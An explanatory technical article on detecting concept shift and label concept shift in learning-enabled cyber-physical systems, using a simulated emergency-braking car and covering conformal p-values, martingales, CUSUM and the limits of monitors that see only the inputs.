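# Detecting Concept Shift and Label Concept Shift in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems

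## What are concept shift and label concept shift, and how do they differ from covariate shift?

Concept shift and label concept shift are changes in the relation between a machine-learning model's inputs and the correct outputs. If this relation changes after training, the model keeps applying the one it learned, and each input may still look ordinary. In covariate shift, the inputs differ from the training examples, but their relation to the correct outputs stays the same.

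These changes matter for safety in learning-enabled cyber-physical systems. In a cyber-physical system, such as a car or a power grid, software controls a physical process. The system is learning-enabled if at least one part of the software learned its task from data. That part, the learning-enabled component f, maps an input x to a prediction f(x). If f(x) differs from the true output y, the error can directly affect the system's physical actions.

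### The emergency braking example

Researchers at Vanderbilt University have tested several monitors for such shifts on the same simulated car. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) describes it most fully. The car drives in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and has an emergency braking system with two neural networks. The first estimates the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead from a camera image of the road. The second, trained by trial and error (reinforcement learning), uses that estimate and the car's speed to set the braking force. This loop repeats every twentieth of a second, and the obstacle fills more of each new image as the car slows and gets closer. For the distance estimator, x is the image, f(x) the estimated distance and y the true distance.

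The car starts about 100 m from a stopped vehicle, at 90 to 100 km/h, and should stop between 1 and 3 m short of it. In one ordinary run, it started 97.56 m away at 96.84 km/h and stopped 1.98 m from the vehicle after seven seconds. That leaves little room for error, though the network's average error on test images was only 0.56 m.

All the training images came from dry or lightly wet weather. Cai and Koutsoukos kept CARLA's precipitation setting, which ranges from 0 to 100, between 0 and 20. In a test run where the setting rose above 20, the distance error grew to almost 11 m, the controller failed to stop the car, and the car hit the vehicle in front. Rain in this simulation is only a visual effect and does not make the road slippery, so the failure was due entirely to the wrong distance estimate.

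### The four shifts

The joint distribution P(x, y) describes how often each pair of input and true output occurs. Probability theory allows two ways of writing it:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y)

P(x) is the distribution of inputs, and P(y|x) is the distribution of true outputs for a given input. P(y) is the distribution of true outputs, and P(x|y) is the distribution of inputs for a given true output. In either product, P(x)P(y|x) or P(y)P(x|y), one factor can change while the other stays the same, which gives four cases. *Variational Autoencoder for Classification and Regression for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Cai, Ozdagli and Koutsoukos, 2022) defines all four.

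| Shift | Changes | Stays the same | Physical example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x) | P(y\|x) | Heavier rain in the camera image |
| Label shift, or target shift | P(y) | P(x\|y) | An unusual spread of distances to the obstacle |
| Concept shift | P(y\|x) | P(x) | Worn brakes: the same speed and pedal pressure, a longer stop |
| Label concept shift | P(x\|y) | P(y) | Vehicles of a new size |

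Three of these examples come from the braking experiments. For covariate shift, the researchers raised the precipitation setting to between 30 and 100, since rain changes the images but not the distance to the car. Label shift could arise from traffic patterns that make some distances much more common than in training. Cai, Ozdagli and Koutsoukos (2021) simulated this in *Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* by deleting every training image with a distance between 15 and 45 m and testing on the full range from 0 to 50 m.

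In the label concept shift experiment, the vehicle ahead was twice its original size. The distribution of distances was unchanged, but a car that size covers more of the image at any given distance. The network had learned what a normal car looks like from 40 m, so at the start of the test run it greatly underestimated the distance to the larger one. An unusually small vehicle would presumably make it overestimate the distance, which is more dangerous. The 2022 paper adds an industrial example, a classifier that learns to identify types of gearbox damage from vibration under a light load. Under a heavy load, the same types of damage produce different vibrations.

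These papers define concept shift but give no physical example. Suppose a learned component predicts a car's stopping distance from its speed and the pressure on the brake pedal. The brake pads wear, but the driver drives as before. Every reading still falls well inside the training data, but a speed and pressure that used to give a stopping distance of 40 m now give 55 m.

The four cases overlap. In a toy version of the distance estimator, the obstacle is near half of the time and far the other half, and it looks either large or small in the image. The component has learned a single rule, that large means near.

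| | Standard cars | Larger vehicles | A mix of tiny cars and trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(near) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| P(large\|near) | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| P(large\|far) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| P(large) | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| P(near\|large) | 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.6 |
| Share of correct answers | 90% | 75% | 60% |

Moving from standard cars to either of the other fleets is a label concept shift, since P(y) stays at one half and P(x|y) changes. With larger vehicles, P(x) changes too, because three in four images now look large, and counting them would reveal the shift. With the mixed fleet, half of the images still look large, so P(x) does not change, and the shift is both a concept shift and a label concept shift. This second shift does more damage than the first, and a monitor that checks only the inputs cannot detect it.

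González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) point out a similar overlap between covariate shift and label concept shift in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*. When the lighting changes or rain gets heavier in front of a camera, P(x) changes while P(y) can stay the same. P(x) is P(x|y) averaged over P(y), so if P(y) stays the same, P(x|y) must have changed. Under the strict definitions, such a change counts as both kinds of shift.

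In rain, an image still implies the same distance. With the double-size vehicle, that depends on the image. If the image could equally well show a normal car at half the distance, the relation between image and distance has changed. If other cues, such as the lane markings, reveal the true distance, only the image is new, and the case is closer to covariate shift.

### Why there are two kinds of concept shift

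The distinction is based on the direction of cause and effect. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) sorts problems into two groups, a division it credits to Fawcett and Flach. In an X→Y problem, the inputs cause the output. The paper's example is credit card fraud, where the user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. In a Y→X problem, the output causes the inputs, as when a disease causes the symptoms a doctor uses to diagnose it.

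In each group, it is natural to write the joint distribution with the cause first, as P(x)P(y|x) when inputs cause outputs and as P(y)P(x|y) when outputs cause inputs. The second factor describes the mechanism that turns causes into effects. Moreno-Torres and colleagues define concept shift as a change in that mechanism while the distribution of the causes stays the same. Under this definition, concept shift is a change in P(y|x) with P(x) fixed in the first group, and a change in P(x|y) with P(y) fixed in the second. Cai and colleagues call the second case label concept shift.

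The braking network has a Y→X problem because the obstacle's position causes the image. The hypothetical stopping-distance predictor has an X→Y problem. Perception components usually infer the state of the world from the sensor reading it produced, so label concept shift is the more likely form in them. Components that forecast the result of an action are more prone to concept shift.

Unlike the Vanderbilt group, Moreno-Torres and colleagues allow covariate shift only in X→Y problems and label shift only in Y→X problems. Under their definitions, heavier rain in the braking example is a concept shift of the second kind, not a covariate shift. They also mention cases in which both factors change together, which they considered rare and, as of 2012, impossible to solve.

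### Conflicting names

Papers use these terms inconsistently, especially "concept shift" and "label concept shift". *Testing for concept shift online* (Vovk, 2020) uses "concept shift" for a change in P(x|y), which is label concept shift in the terms above. Vovk's example is telling colds, flu and Covid-19 apart by their symptoms. Label shift occurs if one disease becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same, while "concept shift" occurs if a new variant brings different symptoms. Vovk's definitions allow both shifts to happen together, unlike those in the table of four shifts, which let only one factor of the joint distribution change.

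The Vanderbilt papers differ in their terminology. Cai, Ozdagli and colleagues, in *Inductive Conformal Out-of-distribution Detection based on Adversarial Autoencoders*, also use "concept shift" for a change in P(x|y) with P(y) fixed. The 2021 paper on dataset shifts uses "label concept shift", but it states only that P(y) stays the same and does not say what changes. Kulinski, Bagchi and Inouye (2021), in *Feature Shift Detection*, call both forms "concept drift".

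Research on data streams uses yet another set of terms. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection for Identifying Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Moriano, Hespeler and colleagues, 2024) defines "real" concept drift as a change in P(y|x) with P(x) fixed, which is concept shift. "Virtual" drift is a change in P(x) with P(y|x) fixed, which is covariate shift. Plain "concept drift" covers any change in the joint distribution, so a concept drift detector may respond only to unfamiliar inputs. Label shift has the most names. González and colleagues call it prior probability shift and list seven others. Because the terms vary so much, the safest way to tell which shift a paper means is to check its formula.

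### How to judge a monitor

A monitor watches a running system and raises an alarm when it finds evidence of a shift. Its *false-alarm rate* is the share of cases without a shift in which it still raises an alarm. A rate of 1 in 100 may be tolerable if each case is a whole drive, but if each case is a single image and the system processes 20 images a second, that rate means a false alarm every five seconds on average. For continuous monitoring, statisticians therefore often use the average run length, the mean number of observations before the first false alarm when nothing has changed.

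*Detection delay* is the number of observations, or the time, between the shift and the alarm. If the rain leaves the training range at image 40 and the alarm comes at image 58, the delay is 18 images, or 0.9 seconds. A car at 97 km/h covers about 24 m in that time. A more sensitive monitor shortens the delay but raises more false alarms. The standard way to handle this trade-off is to set a minimum average run length, then look for the procedure with the smallest expected delay in the worst case. This approach comes from a 1971 paper by the statistician Gary Lorden, and *Beyond boundaries* (2024) surveys his work.

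Some monitors score each example without fixing a threshold for the alarm. For these, researchers report the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen shifted example scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. For example, if three normal examples score 1, 2 and 4 and three shifted ones score 3, 5 and 6, the shifted example scores higher in 8 of the 9 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. Because the AUROC summarises all thresholds, an engineer cannot tell from it how many false alarms to expect at the threshold in use.

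### How scores become alarms

Most of the tests for these shifts rely on *exchangeability*. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) informally defines a sequence of random observations as exchangeable if every ordering of it is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but dependent draws can be too. If you draw two red balls and one blue ball from a bag, one at a time, the blue ball is equally likely to come first, second or third, so the draws are exchangeable. They are not independent, because once the blue ball is out, the rest must be red.

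Camera images from a moving car are not exchangeable because their order matters. As the car approaches an obstacle, the distance falls from 40 m to 39 m to 38 m. Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that evidence computed naively from such a sequence would accumulate even without a shift, and their detectors have to work around this problem.

A *conformal p-value* measures how unusual a new example is. Computing it requires a nonconformity score, which is any number that grows as an example looks less like the training data, and a calibration set, which is data held out from training. The p-value is the share of calibration examples that score at least as high as the new example. With calibration scores of 2, 3, 5, 7, 8, 10, 11, 12, 15 and 20, a new example that scores 14 has a p-value of 0.2, because two of the ten scores are 14 or higher.

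These p-values are appealing because they come with a guarantee that holds for any data distribution. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) proves that if the calibration data and the new example are exchangeable, and the score treats them symmetrically, a p-value of α or less occurs with probability at most α. The guarantee requires counting the new example along with the calibration set, which changes 2/10 to 3/11. Without that correction, an example that scores 25 gets a p-value of exactly zero, and with ten calibration scores, a p-value of zero occurs one time in eleven even when nothing is wrong. The correction hardly matters with the 3,980 calibration images of the later braking experiments.

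One small p-value is weak evidence, so a monitor has to combine many. *Testing randomness* (Vovk, 2019) reviews an online version that ranks each new observation among all those seen so far, including itself, and breaks ties at random. As long as the data are independent draws from one distribution, the resulting p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A monitor can then bet against that uniform distribution.

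The gambler's capital in such a game is a *test martingale*. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) defines this as a process that starts at 1, never goes below zero and, while the null hypothesis is true, has an expected next value equal to its current value. The null hypothesis here is that nothing has changed. If so, the game is fair and no betting strategy is expected to make money, so a large capital is evidence of a shift.

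One fair bet multiplies the capital by 0.5/√p after each p-value p. It is fair because 0.5/√p averages 1 when the p-values are evenly spread between 0 and 1. If the p-values are 0.64, 0.25, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01, the multipliers are 0.625, 1, 2.5, 5 and 5, and the capital goes from 1 to 0.63, 0.63, 1.56, 7.8 and 39.

*Ville's inequality* turns that number into an error guarantee. While the null hypothesis is true, the probability that a test martingale *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α. *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) writes it as

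P(sup S_t ≥ 1/α) ≤ α

where S_t is the capital at time t and sup S_t its highest value over the whole run. A threshold of 20 keeps the probability of any false alarm, however long the monitor runs, to 5%. The capital of 39 in the example has passed it. The threshold can be stricter than necessary: *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) derives lower ones, most simply for users who commit in advance to a maximum number of observations.

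A test martingale can raise an alarm late in a system that runs for months. While nothing is wrong, its bets tend to lose and its capital shrinks. If the capital has fallen to 0.001 by the time a shift arrives, it must grow 20,000-fold to reach an alarm threshold of 20.

*CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum, avoids this by never letting the evidence sink below zero. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it. At each step the procedure adds the new evidence e_t, subtracts an allowance δ, and replaces any negative total with zero:

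S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + e_t − δ)

Here S_t is the running sum, not the gambler's capital, and the alarm sounds when it passes a threshold. With an allowance of 4, a threshold of 15 and evidence of 1, 2, 9, 10 and 12, the sum is 0, 0, 5, 11 and 19, so the fifth observation triggers the alarm. If the shift occurred at the third observation, the delay is two observations. In a longer simulated run in *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019), the data changed at observation 200 and the alarm came at 212.

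CUSUM's guarantee is weaker because its sum keeps restarting and will eventually raise a false alarm. It can limit how often false alarms occur but cannot rule them out, as Vovk notes for the conformal version. The tradeoff is still good. In the classical setting, where the distributions before and after the change are both known, the time between false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold while the detection delay grows only linearly, according to the formulas in *First-order optimal sequential subspace change-point detection* (2018). Raising the threshold from 5 to 10 makes false alarms roughly 150 times rarer and doubles the delay.

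The braking monitors do not meet the conditions of that theory because nobody knows in advance what the shifted data will look like. Cai and Koutsoukos fed martingale values into a CUSUM and chose the allowance and threshold by searching for settings with an average delay below 25 images. Their false-alarm figures are therefore measurements from simulated drives, and no theorem guarantees them.

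## Can a monitor that sees only the inputs detect these shifts?

An input-only monitor raises alarms using only the inputs x and quantities computed from them, such as the component's predictions. It cannot detect a concept shift that leaves the distribution of the inputs unchanged. But label concept shift usually changes that distribution too, and the monitor can then detect the change without access to any true outputs.

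### Why concept shift leaves no trace in the inputs

Suppose a monitor has received n inputs, X = (X_1, …, X_n). Let R be the set of input sequences that trigger its alarm. The probability of an alarm is P(X ∈ R), which depends only on the distribution of X. If a shift leaves that distribution unchanged, then

P_after(X ∈ R) = P_before(X ∈ R)

The left side is the detection rate and the right side is the false-alarm rate, so the monitor raises an alarm exactly as often with the shift as without it. This holds for every n, so collecting more data does not help. Randomizing the alarm rule does not help either, because the added randomness carries no information about the true outputs.

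A monitor that sees only the stopping-distance predictor's inputs might raise a false alarm in one drive out of 100. If the brakes wear but the distribution of speed and pedal-pressure sequences stays the same, the monitor still raises alarms at that rate, even though the predicted stopping distances are now too short.

Many monitors use more than the raw input, such as the prediction f(x), the component's confidence, its embedding (the network's internal representation of x) or its disagreement with another network. All of these are functions of x, so an alarm rule based on them is still a rule about x, with its own set R. The networks learned the old relation between x and y and contain no information about the new one.

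A monitor that trains on the new inputs still has this limit. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) describes one such monitor, the Detectron. It trains extra classifiers to agree with f on the training data and to disagree with f as often as possible on the new inputs. If they disagree with f much more often than similar classifiers do on fresh data from the training distribution, the inputs have probably shifted. After deployment the Detectron receives only inputs, and the missing information could come only from new true outputs or something that depends on them.

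### When the inputs change slightly

The limit also has a version for small changes. The *total-variation distance* δ between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. An alarm is such an event, so

detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ δ

If δ is 0.1 and the false-alarm rate is 1%, the monitor detects the shift at most 11% of the time. Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, states the bound in terms of balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of normal cases that raise no alarm. No input-only monitor can exceed (1 + δ)/2, which is 55% here, compared with 50% for guessing. Sanderink derives this for scores that predict a model's error from its inputs, and credits the basic distinction to earlier work on data streams.

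In both versions, the relevant distribution is that of the whole input sequence. Suppose a sensor reads 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently each time, and after a shift every reading repeats the one before it. Each reading is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, but neighbouring readings, which used to agree half of the time, now always agree. A monitor can detect this shift by comparing neighbouring readings, but not by checking each reading separately. δ is 0 for a single reading and 0.5 for two neighbouring readings.

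This matters in a physical system, where the true outcome often affects later inputs. In a real car with worn brakes, the speed would fall more slowly at the same pedal pressure. The sequence of speed readings would then change even if the overall mix of speeds did not. Monitors of the system's physical response rely on such effects.

Sanderink's paper on ranking stocks illustrates the limit with CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The test keeps the same 10,000 images and shuffles their labels in 95 ways. The classifier's average loss ranges from 0.46 to 16.26 across the shuffles, but its confidence, the entropy of its predictions and the disagreement between two models all have an AUROC of 0.500, no better than chance. When Sanderink corrupts the images instead, the same measures score at least 0.998. The result for shuffled labels was certain in advance, as the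 paper acknowledges, because the images never changed, so it illustrates the proof but is not independent evidence for it.

### Why label concept shift usually shows

P(x) is the average of P(x|y) weighted by P(y), so if P(x|y) changes while P(y) stays fixed, P(x) also changes unless the changes for different values of y cancel out.

Suppose a valve is open (y = 1) half of the time, and a sensor reads 1 with probability 0.8 when the valve is open and 0.2 when it is closed. The learned component predicts whatever the sensor reads, so it is right 80% of the time.

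| | P(y=1) | P(x=1\|y=1) | P(x=1\|y=0) | P(x=1) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 80% |
| Dirty sensor | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 70% |
| Reversed wiring | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 20% |
| Valve open less often | 0.33 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 80% |

Dirt makes the sensor miss more open valves, so P(x=1) falls from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4. A monitor can detect this drop by counting how many readings are 1. If the readings are independent and the alarm sounds when at most 44 out of 100 are 1, the monitor detects the dirty sensor 82% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 14%. With 400 readings and a threshold of 180, these figures improve to 98% and 3%.

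If a technician reverses the wiring, the two probabilities swap and P(x=1) stays at 0.5. The component is now wrong 80% of the time, but a monitor that sees only the readings cannot detect this, however many it collects. The share of open valves among readings of 1 has also dropped from 80% to 20%, so concept shift and label concept shift occur together, as in the mixed fleet of tiny cars and trucks.

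The reason is easy to see if a stands for P(x=1|y=1) and b for P(x=1|y=0). With the valve open half of the time,

P(x=1) = (a + b)/2

accuracy = (1 + a − b)/2

The inputs reveal only the sum of a and b, while the accuracy depends only on their difference.

Exact cancellation is easily broken. If the valve were open only 30% of the time, reversing the wiring would move P(x=1) from 0.38 to 0.62, and a monitor would soon detect the change. With camera images, the changes would have to cancel for every possible image, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

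Even when a monitor detects a change, it cannot identify the kind of change from the inputs alone. If a label shift leaves the valve open only a third of the time, P(x=1) falls to 0.4, just as it does with the dirty sensor, but the accuracy stays at 80%, so the shift is harmless.

Cobb and Van Looveren (2022), in *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors*, point out that detectors without labels can find shifts other than covariate shift, particularly when their users can make assumptions. For example, an engineer who knows that the sensor still works as before can infer from the fall to 0.4 that the valve is open less often. Ginsberg and colleagues state that covariate shift is the only type of shift anyone can identify without true labels. If "identify" means "detect", that is too strong, because a monitor can detect the change caused by the dirty sensor, which is not a case of covariate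 shift.

### What existing monitors use

Monitors that look very different can depend on the same information.

| Monitor | What triggers the alarm | Needs true outputs after training? |
|---|---|---|
| Image autoencoder | It reconstructs the image poorly or encodes it unusually | No |
| Memory-based detector | The image is far from every stored training image | No |
| Output monitor | The component's predictions or confidence change | No |
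| Student-teacher detector | A second model disagrees with the component more often | No |
| Detectron | New classifiers find it easy to disagree on the new inputs | No |
| Error monitor | The component's predictions are wrong more often | Yes |

Of these, only the error monitor can detect a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged, and it has limits of its own.

An *autoencoder* is a network that learns to compress an image and then reconstruct it. In the braking example, Cai and Koutsoukos use the reconstruction error as a nonconformity score. Other designs check whether the compressed version looks unusual, and some process several frames together, so they can also respond to changes in how one image follows another. None of these scores depends on the true outputs.

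#### Memory-based detection

*Memory-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Statistical Guarantees* (Yang, Kaur and colleagues, 2024) replaces the autoencoder with a small set of training images, called memories. The algorithm chooses the memories so that every training image is close to at least one of them, then tries replacements to improve the choice. It measures the distance between images by comparing brightness, contrast and structure in small patches, which matches human judgements of similarity better than comparing single pixels.

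The nonconformity score of a new image is its distance to the nearest memory. The monitor turns each score into a conformal p-value and combines the p-values of recent images by their harmonic mean, which gives small values a lot of weight. For p-values of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.01 and 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.34 but the harmonic mean is only 0.03. This method tolerates dependence between the p-values, which is useful because neighbouring video frames are similar. Yang and colleagues prove that the false-alarm probability for one group of images stays below a chosen level if each normal image is drawn independently from the same distribution as the calibration images. A drive contains many groups, and the bound applies to each group, not to the whole drive.

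In the emergency braking example, the memory-based monitor used 141 memories from training drives in light rain. It detected all 74 drives in heavy rain immediately and raised no false alarms in 26 normal drives. Cai and Koutsoukos's autoencoder also detected all 74 but raised two false alarms and took 56 milliseconds to run, compared with 19 for the memory-based monitor. Another autoencoder design missed all 74.

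Heavy rain is a covariate shift, so these results don't show whether the monitor can detect changes in the relation between image and distance. Yang and colleagues also describe a crash in which the network, trained only with cars ahead, misjudged a cyclist. Their monitor could flag those images and highlight the pixels around the cyclist, since nothing similar was in memory. A double-size vehicle could be harder to detect. If it looks like a normal car at half the distance, the monitor may find a close match in memory that supports the wrong distance.

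#### Student-teacher detection

A student-teacher detector compares the component with a second model that imitates it. In *STUDD* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2021), the component is the teacher. The student trains on the same inputs, with the teacher's predictions as targets instead of the true outputs. During operation, both models make a prediction for each new input, and the Page-Hinkley test, a variant of CUSUM, raises an alarm when they disagree more often than before.

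Cerqueira and colleagues hypothesise that a change in P(y|x) may disturb the agreement between the two models. They also write that a detector without labels can only use P(x), and the proof shows that the second statement is the correct one. If the models disagree on 3% of inputs and P(x) does not change, they will still disagree on 3%, however the true outputs change.

Cerqueira and colleagues' experiments on 19 data streams fit this. After each alarm, the system obtained a batch of true labels and retrained both models. They measured performance by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement with the true labels and 1 for perfect agreement. On a stream of insect recordings with abrupt changes, STUDD reached 0.79, the same as a detector that received every true label immediately, while a model that was never retrained scored 0.56. The changes in this stream were in the input features.

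On data from a bike-rental system, STUDD raised no alarms and scored 0.02, compared with 0.31 for the detector with true labels. A test on each raw input feature raised alarms almost constantly on the same stream and scored 0.33, so the inputs were changing in ways that did not affect the agreement between student and teacher. Reducing x to a single number can discard evidence of such changes, so STUDD's failure here does not demonstrate the limit for concept shift.

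STUDD ranked ninth of ten methods on average performance, but it used fewer labels than any other method that adapted to change. Werner, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Computational Performance Engineering for Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection*, found a similar trade-off in data on forest types. STUDD used only 3% of the labels, while a test on the raw inputs used about half and led to higher accuracy. STUDD also took by far the longest to run.

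Researchers classify STUDD differently because its teacher learns from labelled data. *Robust Stream Classification using Time Neutralising Decision Trees* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) lists it as supervised, while Cerqueira and colleagues call it unsupervised. Only the information available after training matters for which shifts STUDD can detect, and by that standard it is an input-only monitor.

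### Do real shifts change the inputs?

Input-only monitoring can still be defended if pure concept shifts are rare, as Cobb and Van Looveren argue. They consider it a coincidence for a change to alter P(y|x) and leave P(x) exactly as it was, so unless there is a reason to expect one, it is safer to assume that a shift will show in the inputs. The valve example supports them because its cancellation is fragile.

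But a shift that shows in the inputs can still be hard to detect, because even a harmful shift may change them only slightly. Suppose the rewired sensor reads 1 in 25% of cases when the valve is open, instead of 20%. P(x=1) then moves from 0.5 to 0.525, so the cancellation is no longer exact, yet the component is still right only 22.5% of the time. A monitor would need about 6,000 independent readings to detect this change as reliably as it detects the dirty sensor with 400.

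Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues (2024) provide the most direct benchmark evidence in *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors*. They note that input-only detectors miss a change in P(y|x) unless P(x) also changes, and they test seven such detectors on 11 real data streams. Only one stream had both stable periods and known times of change, which are needed to measure missed shifts and false alarms.

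That stream contains 52,848 recordings of insect wingbeats, and the task is to identify the insect. The researchers who collected the data changed the temperature in the trap, which changes how fast the insects beat their wings. If the mix of insects stays the same, this is a label concept shift that changes the distribution of the inputs.

| Detector | Missed shifts, out of 5 | Average delay (recordings) | Average gap between false alarms (recordings) |
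|---|---|---|---|
| BNDM | 0 | 146 | 4,927 |
| CSDDM | 0 | 220 | 2,328 |
| SPLL | 1 | 133 | 5,185 |
| UDetect | 1 | 248 | 1,446 |
| OCDD | 1 | 340 | 3,348 |
| IBDD | 2 | 211 | 2,451 |
| D3 | 3 | 92 | 20,664 |

These results show that input-only detectors can find a real label concept shift. They somewhat overstate the detectors' performance, though, because they come from the best of many settings tried on this same stream. The benchmark also counts a shift as detected if an alarm comes at any time before the next shift, on average about 8,800 recordings later. A detector with a false alarm every 2,300 recordings would often meet that criterion by chance. The short delays are better evidence that the detectors responded to the temperature.

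For the other ten streams, Lukats and colleagues had to use indirect measures, such as the accuracy of a classifier that retrains after every alarm. That accuracy tends to be higher when alarms are frequent, whether or not anything has changed. The benchmark therefore cannot show how often real shifts change the inputs, which the defence depends on.

Artificial streams do not settle the question either, because a detector's score on them depends largely on whether their designer made the inputs change. Lukats and colleagues found that most of the streams in two popular software packages change only P(y|x), by switching the rule that assigns the labels. Input-only detectors cannot respond to that, so the researchers built two new streams in which the inputs change as well. Five of the seven detectors found all 30 shifts in one stream, and six did in the other.

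Another difficulty is that inputs often change harmlessly. Cobb and Van Looveren give the example of a model that identifies skin lesions in patients of all ages. The mix of ages varies during the day, so a recent batch of images will often differ from the training data even though the model works as well as ever. They suggest letting users name a context variable, such as age, and raising an alarm only for differences that variable does not explain.

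## How do the monitors designed for cyber-physical systems work?

The Vanderbilt group's monitors reconstruct each camera image several times and raise an alarm if the errors stay unusually large. The researchers also trained the monitors' network to organise images by the component's prediction, to help it detect changes in the relation between inputs and outputs.

### Preparing the monitor

The monitors use *inductive conformal anomaly detection*, a framework developed by Laxhammar and Falkman. The original conformal method recomputes the nonconformity scores of all the other examples whenever a new one arrives, which is too slow for a moving car. The inductive version computes them once, in advance. Engineers divide the training data into a proper training set, which trains the scoring network, and a calibration set, which shows what scores normal images get. In the braking example, Cai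 and colleagues used 15,920 images for training and 3,980 for calibration. While the car drives, the monitor needs only the trained network and a sorted list of the 3,980 calibration scores.

Cai and Koutsoukos considered a detector based on single p-values too sensitive, so theirs combines several.

The calibration images must resemble images from a new drive. In 2021, Cai and colleagues collected them in additional simulations, but their 2022 paper describes randomly dividing 19,900 images into training and calibration sets. If neighbouring images from one drive end up in both sets, the calibration images are nearly identical to training images, and the network reconstructs them unusually well. Normal images from a new drive would then get p-values that are too small.

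The scoring network is a *variational autoencoder*. An ordinary autoencoder encodes each image as a single list of numbers, called a code. A variational autoencoder instead produces a mean and a spread for each number, so it can sample many slightly different codes for the same image and reconstruct the image from each. The code in the braking example has 1,024 numbers.

Cai and colleagues use a version that Zhao, Adeli and colleagues (2019), in *Variational AutoEncoder For Regression*, designed to estimate people's ages from brain scans. It predicts the age, reconstructs the scan and arranges the codes by age. For the braking system, distance takes the place of age. Training maximises

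L = −D(q(c|x) ‖ p(c)) + E[log p(x|z)] − E[D(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|c))]

Here x is the image, c the predicted distance and z the code. The network's regressor supplies q(c|x), its encoder supplies q(z|x), and its decoder supplies p(x|z). D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero if they are the same. E is an average over random draws of z or c. Cai and colleagues call L a loss, but higher values are better because L is a lower bound on the log probability that the model gives to the image.

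In general, the term −D(q(c|x) ‖ p(c)) keeps the predicted distances close to a prior distribution p(c). When the true distances are available, as in training, Zhao and colleagues replace this term with log q(c|x), evaluated at the true distance, to reward accurate predictions.

E[log p(x|z)] is higher when reconstructions are more accurate. With the standard assumption of Gaussian pixel noise, log p(x|z) is minus half the squared difference between image and reconstruction, plus a constant.

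The term −E[D(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|c))] ties the code to the distance. Here p(z|c) is the distribution of codes for distance c, and in Zhao and colleagues' design its centre moves along a straight line as c grows. If an image's code is centred on the point for 20 m, the network predicts 23 m, and both distributions have a spread of 1, the penalty is 3²/2 = 4.5, so training pushes the code and the prediction together. The braking monitor replaces the straight line with a small neural network.

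In 2022, Cai and colleagues split training into two phases. They first trained the predictor and froze it, then trained the rest of the network on the reconstruction and code terms alone. They also tried setting the balance between these two terms automatically, which improved the reconstructions but made the codes separate the classes less cleanly.

### From an image to an alarm

For each new image x, the monitor goes through five steps:

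1. The encoder draws N codes for x, and the decoder turns each one into a reconstruction x̂_k.
2. Each reconstruction gets a nonconformity score, α_k = ‖x − x̂_k‖², which is the sum of the squared pixel differences.
3. Each score becomes a conformal p-value p_k. If 40 of the 3,980 calibration scores are at least as large, p_k is about 0.01.
4. The *simple mixture martingale* combines the N p-values: M = ∫₀¹ ∏ₖ ε p_k^(ε−1) dε
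5. A CUSUM adds up the logarithms: S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + ln M_{t−1} − δ). The alarm sounds when S_t passes a threshold τ.

The martingale is again a gambler's capital. Each p-value multiplies it by ε p^(ε−1), where ε, a number between 0 and 1, sets how heavily the gambler bets on small p-values. Setting ε = 0.5 gives the earlier bet of 0.5/√p. The best ε depends on p-values that have not arrived yet, so the mixture spreads the starting capital evenly over all values of ε. Fedorova, Gammerman and colleagues (2012), in *Plug-in martingales for testing exchangeability on-line*, describe this and other betting strategies. After ten p-values of 0.01, the capital would be about 10 million with ε = 0.5, about 180 million with the mixture and about 1.1 billion with the best ε.

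M resets to 1 for each image, and the CUSUM accumulates evidence across images. It uses the logarithm of M because M can become very large.

In 2021, Cai and colleagues used N = 10, δ = 4 and τ = 40. If all ten p-values equal p, the martingale simplifies to

M = ∫₀¹ ε¹⁰ p^(10(ε−1)) dε

For small p, this is very close to p⁻¹⁰ × 10! / (10 ln(1/p))¹¹. With p = 0.01, that gives 10²⁰ × 3,628,800 / 46.05¹¹, or about 1.8 × 10⁸. The table covers one normal image and three unusual ones.

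| Image | All ten p-values | M | ln M | ln M − δ | Sum after adding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.5 | 0.20 | −1.6 | −5.6 | 0 |
| Unusual | 0.01 | 1.8 × 10⁸ | 19.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Unusual | 0.01 | 1.8 × 10⁸ | 19.0 | 15.0 | 30.1 |
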